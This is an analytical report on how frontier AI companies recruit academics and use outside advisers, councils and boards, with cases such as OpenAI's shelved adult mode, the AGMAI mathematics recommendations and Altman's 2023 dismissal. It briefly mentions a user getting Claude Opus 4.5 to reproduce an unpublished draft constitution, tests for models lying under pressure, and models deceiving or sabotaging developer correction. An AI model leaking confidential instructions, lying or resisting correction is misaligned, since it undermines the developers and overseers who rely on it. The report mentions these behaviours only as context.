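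Anthropic hired Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia in March 2026, after he had served on its council of outside economic advisers (Hendrick 2025, *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*). Chad Jones of Stanford, known for his models of how new ideas drive growth, had also joined by July. Tiku (2026) reported in the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Imas, Jones and Korinek had all published research on the potential benefits of highly advanced AI before they moved.

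Company economists can work with records of what customers ask the models to do, while outsiders see only what the company releases. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) studied more than a million ChatGPT conversations, using software to sort the messages so that no researcher had to read them. More than 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. Anthropic regularly publishes an Economic Index, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as data on the business activities that its customers are automating. Anthropic's *Economic Research* also lists interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, which an outside economist could have arranged, and two studies that an outsider could not have done: an analysis of 207,000 sessions in which scientists used Claude, and a report on how AI is changing employment inside Anthropic.

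### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Korinek, Jones and colleagues published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a model of the American economy. It treats the economy as a very large number of tasks, some of which people do with AI. The gain in productivity depends on three numbers:

*gain ≈ m × d × a*

Here *m* is the share of all tasks that AI affects, *d* is the share of the work on those tasks that people do with AI, and *a* is the productivity gain each time they use it, on a logarithmic scale. In mid-2026 *m* was about 14% and *d* about 10%, so people were using AI for about 1.4% of all work. The table shows the model's results for 2030. The unemployment rates for the two faster scenarios come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

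| 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks affected (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Work on them done with AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI (*m × d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Gain each time (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| *m × d × a* | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment | about 3.9% | 4.6% | nearly 12% |

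GDP rises by more than *m × d × a* because higher productivity also attracts investment. Both the effect on GDP and the value of *m × d × a* are 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. Korinek and colleagues chose all the 2030 values of *m*, *d* and *a* themselves. They call the scenarios illustrative and don't assign probabilities to them.

Anthropic's private data therefore contributed less than one might expect. The 14% comes from Claude's usage records, but the 10% is based on a Census Bureau survey of firms. Data from conversations with Claude had suggested that it made people nearly five times as productive at a task, but Korinek and colleagues relied instead on field trials and evidence from leading firms, and started from gains of 35% to 57%. Anthropic had already published the Claude usage figures they used, so an economist at a university could have built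 much the same model.

In all three scenarios, AI's help with research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because physical tasks such as laboratory work still slow research down. This result is in some tension with Anthropic's announcement of its research institute, which described the acceleration of AI development as a core conviction. Jones had made a similar argument before he joined. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compared production to a chain whose weak links are the tasks AI cannot do, so the large gains arrive only when most of those links are gone. The new model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up, so Korinek and colleagues regard their productivity figure as a likely lower bound.

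Working inside a company may also distort an economist's judgement. Ben Moll, an economist who commented on a draft of the scenarios, suggests in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) that AI insiders expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy.

### Can usage data predict job losses?

Pamela Mishkin led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026. While there, she pushed it to share data on how people use ChatGPT, but she told Tiku that such data are a poor guide to who will lose their job. A worker's conversations with a chatbot show what the worker is doing, but she argues that one has to watch the employer redesign its workflow to learn whether an AI agent is about to replace that worker.

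Chat records may not reveal that a worker is about to be laid off. If two call-centre workers at different firms use ChatGPT to draft replies to customers, their records could look identical even if one firm is happy with the arrangement and the other is building an agent to answer every customer by itself. Chat records also exclude people whom a company decides not to hire. In Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies, people described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

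The scenarios support Mishkin's argument. Their unemployment figures depend heavily on how easily displaced office workers can move into other occupations and how quickly employers create jobs in those occupations, and Claude's records contain neither. Korinek and colleagues took the usual rate of switching from government surveys, then assumed switching would be harder in the two faster scenarios. They acknowledge that nobody can estimate precisely how hard it will be before AI has displaced many workers.

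Employment data come closer to what Mishkin wants. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but the AI-related employment gap for young workers had widened to 19%. In Britain, more than thirty firms, including BT and Rolls-Royce, have agreed to give a new institute data on AI in their workplaces, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*.

Chatterji's team still presents usage data as evidence about jobs, for example at OpenAI's *Virtual Event: Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data*. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since usage data can show which tasks people already give to AI even if it doesn't predict what employers will do next. Mishkin also thinks the companies focus too much on a future in which AI replaces every worker, and too little on whether it makes existing jobs worse.

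Chatterji argues for publishing quickly because it lets policymakers and business leaders act "while the window for making decisions is still open", Tiku reports. Economics journals often take more than a year to publish a paper. Korinek and colleagues finished surveying 10,980 American adults on 23 August 2026, and newspapers were covering the results on 9 September. More than 20 people, including prominent academic economists, had commented on an earlier version of the paper, which partly substitutes for formal review.

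Publishing quickly is easier to justify for data than for conclusions, because other economists can check figures that a company releases early. A quick conclusion can make headlines before anyone has checked the figures behind it, and companies have an obvious reason to rush out conclusions that suit them. In July 2026 Google released a report which found that AI was helping workers, not replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the finding. An early analysis from Chatterji's team accompanied an announcement in which OpenAI said that ChatGPT had saved teachers nearly six hours a week.

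### Philosophers and Claude's principles

Some philosophers at Anthropic write instructions that affect its models. Amanda Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy from New York University, is the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, wrote substantial parts of it. The constitution describes how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic uses it in training, partly by having Claude write example conversations and rank possible answers by how well they follow it.

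Writing Claude's constitution meant deciding, for example, whether Claude may tell a white lie to spare someone's feelings. Many people would, but the constitution tells Claude not to. It also meant deciding what Claude should do if its developers try to correct it and it believes they are wrong. Claude may object, but it should not deceive them or sabotage the correction. Another choice was whether to write rules for each situation or explain the reasons and rely on Claude's judgement. The constitution mostly explains its reasons, with a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

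A software engineer could also write a set of principles, but someone has to notice when two of them conflict and decide which should give way. Moral philosophers have argued about such questions for centuries. Writing Anthropic's constitution does not in itself give Askell or Carlsmith a say in whether the company releases a model.

Ben Levinstein, who specializes in decision theory and the theory of knowledge, joined Anthropic while on leave from the University of Illinois and then decided to give up his tenured position. *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)*, a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, asked whether a tenured philosopher had ever left for an AI company before. A reader pointed to Lisa Miracchi Titus, who had left a tenured position at the University of Denver for Meta.

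Levinstein's academic work shows why an AI company might want him. In 2023 he and Daniel Herrmann tested two methods meant to detect, from activity inside a language model, whether it believed a statement. The methods failed on changes as simple as adding "not" to a sentence. A company that wants to know when its model is lying needs people who can find such faults and explain what it would mean for a model to believe something.

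### Mathematicians and physicists

Physicists were improving language models before most governments had heard of them. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who worked on scaling laws before they co-founded Anthropic, both trained as theoretical physicists. In 2020 they and their colleagues found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, followed a simple law as compute (*C*) increased:

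*loss ∝ C*<sup>−0.05</sup>

Ten times as much compute therefore reduces the loss by about 11%, and a company can calculate this before paying for the larger run. Physicists look for laws of this form in many natural systems.

Maissam Barkeshli, who joined Anthropic in July 2026, was a physicist at the University of Maryland (张 incorrectly says the University of Virginia). He studies exotic states of matter and had also worked on how neural networks train. In 2024, he and Dayal Singh Kalra studied why training goes better when a network's adjustments start small and grow. They found that this lets the network tolerate larger adjustments later. That knowledge is useful to anyone who trains large models, so Anthropic probably wanted his expertise as well as the prestige of a physics professor.

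Other scientists use the models for research, which both tests and advertises them. Alex Lupsasca, who studies black holes, joined OpenAI's science team in 2025. In February 2026 he and his colleagues published a formula that an OpenAI model had first conjectured. The formula describes an interaction that physicists had generally assumed could not happen between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together.

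Scientists don't have to join a company to use AI in their research. 爱范儿 mentions Rogerio Jorge, a physicist who used AI to write open-source software for nuclear fusion, and Barna Saha, a computer scientist who proved a result in high-dimensional geometry with help from an OpenAI model. A job at the company adds access to unreleased models and the chance to influence how the next model learns.

A company can also reassign the researchers it hires. When Google moved John Jumper to its coding team, the mathematician Jonas Adler, who had also worked on AlphaFold, moved too. According to 爱范儿, their colleagues went to enzyme design, genomics, fusion and a research assistant built on Gemini. Jumper and Adler both later chose to join Anthropic. A smaller number of mathematicians have gone into safety, including Jacob Tsimerman, who announced minutes after winning the field's highest award that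 he was joining OpenAI's safety division.

### Skill, credibility or access?

The need for skill explains well why the companies hire philosophers and physicists. Askell was not a famous professor when Anthropic hired her, so her academic reputation was not the reason. Levinstein and Barkeshli had both published on problems the companies need to solve.

The need for technical skills also explains why the companies hire some economists. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Senior Economist* (2025) offered $280,000 to $400,000 for someone who could design surveys, separate cause from correlation and handle large government datasets. An unknown economist with those skills adds little to a company's reputation. Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the ChatGPT study, now works on measuring AI capabilities at METR, according to its staff page, *Tom Cunningham*. An economist's skills evidently have technical uses.

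Anthropic also wants economists to inform its own choices. Peter McCrory, its chief economist, is exploring whether the company can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. In The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), he said he did not know whether this was possible. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who came from OpenAI, is responsible for connecting the economics team's work to model training. Neither role has yet led to a publicly known change in a product.

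Credibility matters more for the senior professors. In July 2026 more than 200 economists signed a statement calling on governments to prepare for AI. Korinek was one of the organisers, and Lichtenberg (2026) introduced him as a University of Virginia professor, four months after Anthropic hired him. Korinek had disclosed the connection a month earlier, when he listed Anthropic beside the university in the slides for a Bank of England lecture, *Transformative AI* (2026). But his professorship gives his views some of an outsider's authority. Jones likewise sits on a Federal Reserve task force on AI as an independent expert, according to Anthropic.

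Anthropic can use this authority politically. *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), its advice to governments, cites research by McCrory and an earlier paper by Korinek. Anthropic also launched its institute while it was suing the US government, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. The timing is weak evidence of a political motive, though, because Anthropic built the institute partly from existing teams.

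The academics gain a bigger audience. When the scenarios came out, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs the institute, used them on national radio to tell policymakers to "get ready to spend", according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Few university working papers get that kind of publicity. A company job may also make an expert more welcome in Washington. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Tiku that a friend on Capitol Hill had claimed lawmakers prefer experts with some tie to industry.

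Better evidence could distinguish these motives. If the companies mainly need the recruits' skill, their records should include decisions that the recruits changed. For example, the records might show that Anthropic redesigned a product at some cost because McCrory's team found it would displace workers.

The most useful record for judging the credibility of a company's research would be a list of every study it began, including those it dropped. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, summarises a New York Times report in which anonymous sources said that OpenAI had cancelled or sidelined studies on subjects including the gender gap in ChatGPT use and long-run economic forecasts. Chris Lehane, the executive whom the sources held responsible, said the company wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Anthropic has published several unflattering findings, but Saunders notes that a reputation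 for candour is valuable too. A harder test would be whether it published a result likely to drive customers away.

Access to private data is the easiest of these attractions to test, because a company can share data without hiring anyone. In 2026 OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* invited outside economists to propose joint projects, which it judged partly on how well they fit its priorities. If economists who can get the data they want through such programmes still take company jobs as often as other economists do, something other than the data is attracting them.

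## How are outside advisers chosen, and do companies follow their advice?

Frontier AI companies nearly always pick their outside advisers themselves. Some advisers sit on a standing council, such as the group of economists that Anthropic consults, where Anton Korinek served before the company hired him. Companies also take on individual advisers, and they sometimes ask outsiders to comment on a single document before publishing it.

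### Individual advisers

OpenAI had five advisers when it launched in December 2015. Brockman and Sutskever named them in one sentence of the launch post, without stating their duties, pay or length of service. Most already had some tie to the project. Yoshua Bengio had helped Brockman draw up his list of researchers to hire. Pieter Abbeel had supervised the doctorate of John Schulman, one of the founding staff, and Sergey Levine had written papers with both Abbeel and Schulman. Vishal Sikka ran Infosys, an Indian technology company that was one of OpenAI's donors. The fifth was Alan Kay, a computer scientist known for his work in the 1970s on graphical interfaces.

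Bengio's help with the list, which came before the launch, is the best-documented contribution by any of them. Abbeel joined OpenAI's payroll in June 2016, so he was an outsider for only about six months. Little is publicly known about what Kay, Levine and Sikka advised, or whether OpenAI asked them for much advice.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, and became a safety adviser to xAI in July 2023. He has said he takes a salary of one dollar and holds no shares, to avoid a conflict of interest. The risk framework that xAI published in August 2025 relies partly on tests his centre helped to create, including one for whether a model lies under pressure. This may reflect his influence, though the tests are public and xAI might have chosen them without him.

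Hendrycks also defended xAI when researchers at rival companies criticised it for releasing its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without publishing any safety results. He said xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and the company published results the following month. He evidently knew about the tests before other outsiders did. He may have urged xAI to publish the results at launch and been refused, or he may never have raised the issue.

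### Standing councils

Companies can consult several specialists at once by setting up a council, and they usually announce the members' names. The table lists five councils that companies set up for themselves.

| Council | Announced | Members | Subject | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | January 2014 | Never published | Use of DeepMind's technology | Unclear |
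| Google's external advisory council | March 2019 | 8 | Ethics of Google's AI | Dissolved after nine days |
| Anthropic's economic council | April 2025 | 10 by June 2025 | AI's effects on jobs and growth | Active in August 2026 |
| Anthropic's national security council | August 2025 | 11 | Government uses of AI | Unclear |
| OpenAI's well-being council | October 2025 | 8 at first | Healthy use of ChatGPT and Sora, its video app | Six members listed in June 2026 |

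Google promised the ethics board when it bought DeepMind, and outsiders have learned about it mostly from people who attended. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, the board first met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman present. Musk was unimpressed. OpenAI's launch post of December 2015 lists both men as donors. A company that let two people into a private discussion of AI safety and then saw them fund a competitor might well tell its next advisers less.

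In 2019 Google named the eight members of its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was due to meet four times that year. Within days the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti had withdrawn, and more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. The company had said little about how it chose the members, which made it hard to defend any of them when staff objected.

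Anthropic (2025) gave its economic council the narrower job of advising on the economic effects of AI and on what the company's Economic Index should study. Verdict lists Oeindrila Dube of the University of Chicago and Tyler Cowen of George Mason University among the founding members. Korinek told Hendrick that his role was to offer research guidance and comment on Anthropic's assessments of economic impact. In August 2026, the labour economist Ioana Marinescu's University of Pennsylvania profile still listed the council as a current role (Kleinman Center, *Ioana Marinescu*).

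It is unclear whether Anthropic pays these economists. A council seat may also serve as a long job trial, as it perhaps did for Korinek.

For its national security council, Anthropic chose former senators and former officials from the defence, intelligence, energy and justice departments. Members include former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan (CDO Magazine, 2025). Anthropic wanted them to help it find uses for AI in government, deepen its public-sector partnerships and develop industry standards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way to secure the company's place in a lucrative market. If that was the aim, it did not work for long, because by the following March Anthropic was suing the US government. The council may have advised for or against the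 confrontation, or not advised on it at all.

OpenAI explained its choices more fully than the others. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally, and then widened the search to psychology, psychiatry, youth development, and the study of how people use computers. The members include David Bickham, who studies social media and children's mental health at Boston Children's Hospital, and Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech. The council holds recurring meetings with OpenAI and advises its product teams, but OpenAI states that it remains responsible for its decisions. The announcement does not mention a fee or confidentiality terms.

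A news report, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, immediately pointed out a gap in the membership. By then, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, was suing OpenAI. They allege that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT more than 200 times. OpenAI had psychiatrists and other clinicians in a separate physician network, so it may have thought the subject was covered. The same report lists Andrew Przybylski, who studies technology and human behaviour, among the original members. He was not among the six members listed on OpenAI's page the following June, and the page did not explain the change.

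### The mathematicians form their own group

In September 2026 OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board because it urgently needed to decide how to release a set of new proofs. Its announcement of 21 September, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, said that a model the company had begun training on 28 August had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had by then endorsed a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, that called on AI companies to deal urgently with the problems they were causing for the field.

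The mathematicians declined to be OpenAI's board. With the company's agreement, they set up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) and invited others to join. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the group would advise any AI company that needed it (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

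OpenAI therefore chose some of the members who selected the rest, but it had little control after that. Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that only the nine members take part in their conversations. They are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study, an independent research centre in Princeton, provides legal, technical and press support. Apart from what Hairer calls "the obvious confidentiality requirements", the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult. They publish their recommendations, so anyone can compare the advice with what a company then does.

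### Reviewers of Claude's constitution

Before Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, it asked outsiders and earlier Claude models for their views. It thanks about 15 of the outsiders by name in the acknowledgements. Two are Catholic clergy: Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Los Altos, California, who has a degree in computer science, and Paul Tighe, an Irish bishop who trained in moral theology. Anthropic said it would probably consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on later versions too.

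Reviewing a document is a much smaller commitment than joining a council. The reviewer reads a draft, sends comments and may never learn whether the company used them. Anthropic did not say how it picked the reviewers, whether it paid them, or what it allowed them to say afterwards. The reviewers included a priest and a bishop, which suggests that Anthropic wanted views from moral traditions that few of its own staff would know well, but it is hard to tell whether it chose the reviewers deliberately or mostly asked people its staff had met.

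### What became of the advice

To judge whether an adviser had any influence, it helps to know whether the company consulted the adviser before deciding, whether the adviser had the relevant facts, whether the advice was recorded, and whether the company followed it. Following the advice proves little by itself, since the company may have meant to do the same thing anyway. The best evidence would be a recorded objection that the company first resisted and then accepted.

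OpenAI cites its parental controls as an example of how advice has been useful. In 2025, before the well-being council formally existed, the company asked individual members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. It says their comments shaped the tone, so that the messages would feel caring to both teenagers and parents. The consultation came early enough to influence the feature, and OpenAI apparently followed the advice. But the only record is OpenAI's summary, and the experts were helping with a feature the company already wanted. The same is probably true of a feature that lets adults nominate a trusted contact, which OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) credits partly to work with the council.

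### Adult mode

OpenAI introduced the council on 14 October 2025. Hours later, Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. According to The Decoder, he had not warned employees. The council had met OpenAI's teams in person the week before, but there is no sign that the company asked it about allowing erotica.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. All eight members warned against it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They thought users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that children would almost certainly get access to adult mode. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

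At one point, OpenAI's age check misclassified about 12% of underage users as adults, which supports the members' worry about children. It is unclear whether they knew this figure when they gave their warning.

OpenAI continued with its plans for the feature despite the council's concerns. It had planned to launch in December, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, partly to work on other products, and later that month the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, subjects close to the council's concerns.

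OpenAI shelved erotic ChatGPT, as its advisers wanted, but it also had other reasons to do so. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers struggled to make a model produce explicit text without also producing illegal scenarios. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and the company faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. Investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a product with little upside, which The Next Web says may have been the decisive objection. Business Today (2026) also attributes the decision to employees' and investors' concerns.

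The timing also suggests that the council's unanimous warning was not enough by itself, since OpenAI would probably have stopped in January if it had been. Still, the warning may have worked indirectly. Employees who already disliked the project could now point out that every outside expert agreed, and investors could read in the press what the company's own advisers thought. The Journal's report came out in March, between the last postponement and the news that OpenAI had shelved the feature. The leak may therefore have influenced OpenAI more than the meeting did, although two events in the same month are weak evidence that one caused the other.

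### The release of the proofs

The mathematicians' case is much easier to follow because both sides published documents. Eight days after its launch, AGMAI issued *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), based partly on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. OpenAI released its results a week later, on 6 October, and described its choices in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

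| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Called it important to continue |
| Put results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while it explored alternatives |
| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of the compute used |
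| Explain how many comparable problems the models tried and failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of problems attempted |
| Put proofs into a form that a computer can check, as far as possible | Did so for many proofs and promised more |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the proofs, and let independent non-profits choose the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, with details to come |

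OpenAI consulted the group before the release but after the model had solved the problems, so the first request in the table could affect only future work. It is also unclear how much the advisers knew. The mathematicians who answered the survey were judging results that OpenAI had announced without details, but the group's nine members may have seen more in confidence.

OpenAI took a fair amount of the advice about the release itself. The statistics on attempted problems are a real concession, because publishing only successes makes a model look better than it is. The ten summaries are a weaker effort, since the release had more than 700 files. OpenAI also admitted that it needed to improve the citations and exposition, which AGMAI had asked it to do before the release.

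OpenAI refused the request that would have burdened it most. It said it wanted to release the model responsibly and had to keep testing its internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists. That is a serious argument, since a company can hardly learn what a model can do without giving it hard problems. But AGMAI had objected to a company exploring a field with a tool that people in the field cannot use, and OpenAI did not answer that objection.

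In both this case and the adult-mode case, OpenAI was more willing to take advice on how to do something than on whether to do it. This is to be expected, because rewording a message to parents takes very little effort, while giving up a product or a line of research can be a major loss, and outsiders cannot force the company to accept that loss.

Outside advisers' influence is hardest to judge in the case of Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic named the reviewers it consulted before publication but did not publish their comments. In late 2025 a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of an earlier version, and Amanda Askell confirmed that the text was based on a real document. Comparing that text with the published constitution shows what changed, but not who asked for each change. Anthropic's staff were also revising the document throughout, so a change may not have come from a reviewer.

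### Respectability without power

Critics of advisory councils think companies use them mainly to look responsible. Fortune (2025) raised this possibility when OpenAI announced an advisory commission for its non-profit in April 2025. A week earlier, a group of non-profits and labour organisations had asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI from removing the non-profit's control over its business. The commission could add to OpenAI's credibility when the company badly needed it. Robert Ross, a health philanthropist on the commission, later joined the well-being council too.

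The day after OpenAI released its proofs, the Association for Human Mathematics, a group that wants the field to stay centred on human understanding, accused the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the central premise of its advice (AHM, 2026). It also urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The accusation is partly right, because OpenAI credited AGMAI's advice in its post without mentioning that AGMAI had asked it to stop testing. A reader who didn't follow the link would assume that the two broadly agreed. But "central premise" is an overstatement. Although AGMAI put that request first, it wrote its other recommendations for companies that continue anyway, and OpenAI acted on several of those.

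Hairer had expected this. He wrote in September that the companies could ignore the group and would try to spin whatever it said, and that they could publicize their version far more effectively than nine mathematicians could. He joined anyway because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about companies releasing results badly if they had refused to explain how to do it properly. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch luddites. He had supported the statement asking companies to address the problem, and felt it would be hypocritical to back out at the first chance to talk to one.

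Jerome Buzzi, who commented on Hairer's essay, was not convinced. He wrote that if the companies had wanted to meet academic standards, they could easily have hired mathematicians to help them. OpenAI did have mathematicians on its staff, and its announcement mentions their surprise at how fast the model was improving. They could have told the company to cite earlier papers and write readable introductions, but they could not speak for mathematicians outside the company. That is a reason to want a famous and independent group even if its advice contains few surprises. The group could still be useful to mathematicians, because AGMAI's list made each omission visible, whereas OpenAI's staff could give the same advice in private and be overruled without anyone noticing.

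A better defence of advisers who work in private is that when they talk a company out of a bad idea early on, there is nothing to announce, so outsiders never hear of it. Outsiders tend to hear about advice when a dispute leaks, as with adult mode, or when a company wants credit, as with parental controls, and neither kind of case is representative. OpenAI talked to psychologists about parental controls before it had a council to publicise, and those conversations might have stayed unknown if it hadn't cited them when it later introduced one. An executive may also be more willing to show an unfinished plan to an adviser who will not write about it, and the adviser can then object while the plan is still easy to change.

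Any of these companies may or may not be doing all of this, and a company that names its advisers in an announcement is asking the public to assume that it is. AGMAI's terms suggest a reasonable compromise, in which advisers deliberate in private, keep the company's secrets, and publish their recommendations. On those terms, the well-being council could have published its January warning about adult mode without revealing anything about OpenAI's technology, since Altman had already announced the plan.

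## What power do outside directors and trustees have?

A majority of OpenAI's directors could have ordered the company to stop adult mode, whereas its advisers could only warn against it.

Directors get their authority from company law. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, the board has the final say over a company's business, and it appoints and dismisses the chief executive. A director can also demand to see company records relevant to the role, while an adviser sees what the company chooses to show. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and can be sued if they breach them. A trustee's powers come from the document that set up the trust and from any shares the trust holds.

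OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors have more freedom than most. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run it. Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to weigh the public's interests against the price.

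Nobody outside the company can force directors to put safety ahead of profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, and at a listed company they must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares. A person harmed by an AI model has no such right. The legal form therefore lets directors put safety first but leaves the choice to them, so it matters who they are.

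### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation backed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the company's work on safety and governance. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with this larger proposal.

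According to its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy received no shares for its grant and expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI, not from the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, a company at the frontier would have far more influence over the outcome than a group that only studied the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and for careful study of future policy problems.

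OpenAI's launch post favoured spreading AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might be safer kept secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them, but it expected more to arise and saw this as a reason to be involved with OpenAI.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that it took technical advice from two researchers at OpenAI, the organisation it was about to fund. The two researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A director who lives with two of the staff will hear about problems that are left out of board papers, but he may find it awkward to criticise their work.

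Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, criticized the grant, pointing out that $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had promised. He argued that if OpenAI barely needed the money, it must have wanted the endorsement of a funder trusted by people worried about AI risk. A commenter replied that pledged money was not the same as money received. The commenter was right, because OpenAI had received only about $133 million by 2021, and the grant made up nearly a quarter of that.

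That helps OpenAI's side less than it seems to. Hoffman had already answered that if the money did matter, Open Philanthropy had helped expand an organisation he thought was making AI more dangerous. Defenders of the grant believe that without it OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner than 2019 and grown at much the same pace. If so, the grant did little harm, but its value depends almost entirely on what Karnofsky achieved as a director.

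There is little public evidence that Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board changed the company. Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had changed anything concrete there. Supporters of the grant say that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, and that confidentiality prevents anyone from giving details. But the Amodeis' group began to leave over safety while he was still on the board. He may have won unreported changes, but he did not settle the dispute that mattered most to the people he knew best there.

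Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic's technical staff, where he works on safety planning day to day but has no vote on Anthropic's board.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board later in 2021. By November 2023 she was one of three outside directors, along with Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held the other three seats. Three directors had left earlier that year, so four votes were enough for a majority. The outside directors needed one insider to vote with them, and Sutskever did.

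On 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its compute, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

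Altman returned within four days. All the directors who had removed him then left the board except D'Angelo, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board.

No court overturned the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had full legal control of OpenAI, but most of its value lay in employees who could leave. Altman could have rebuilt much of the company elsewhere with the same researchers and Microsoft's chips, while the board kept the name and the non-profit's mission.

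Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which would have been hard to complete if the company collapsed. Many staff liked Altman, and many were angry that the board would not explain itself. Each of these was a reason to sign the letter, so the number of signatures can't show which was strongest.

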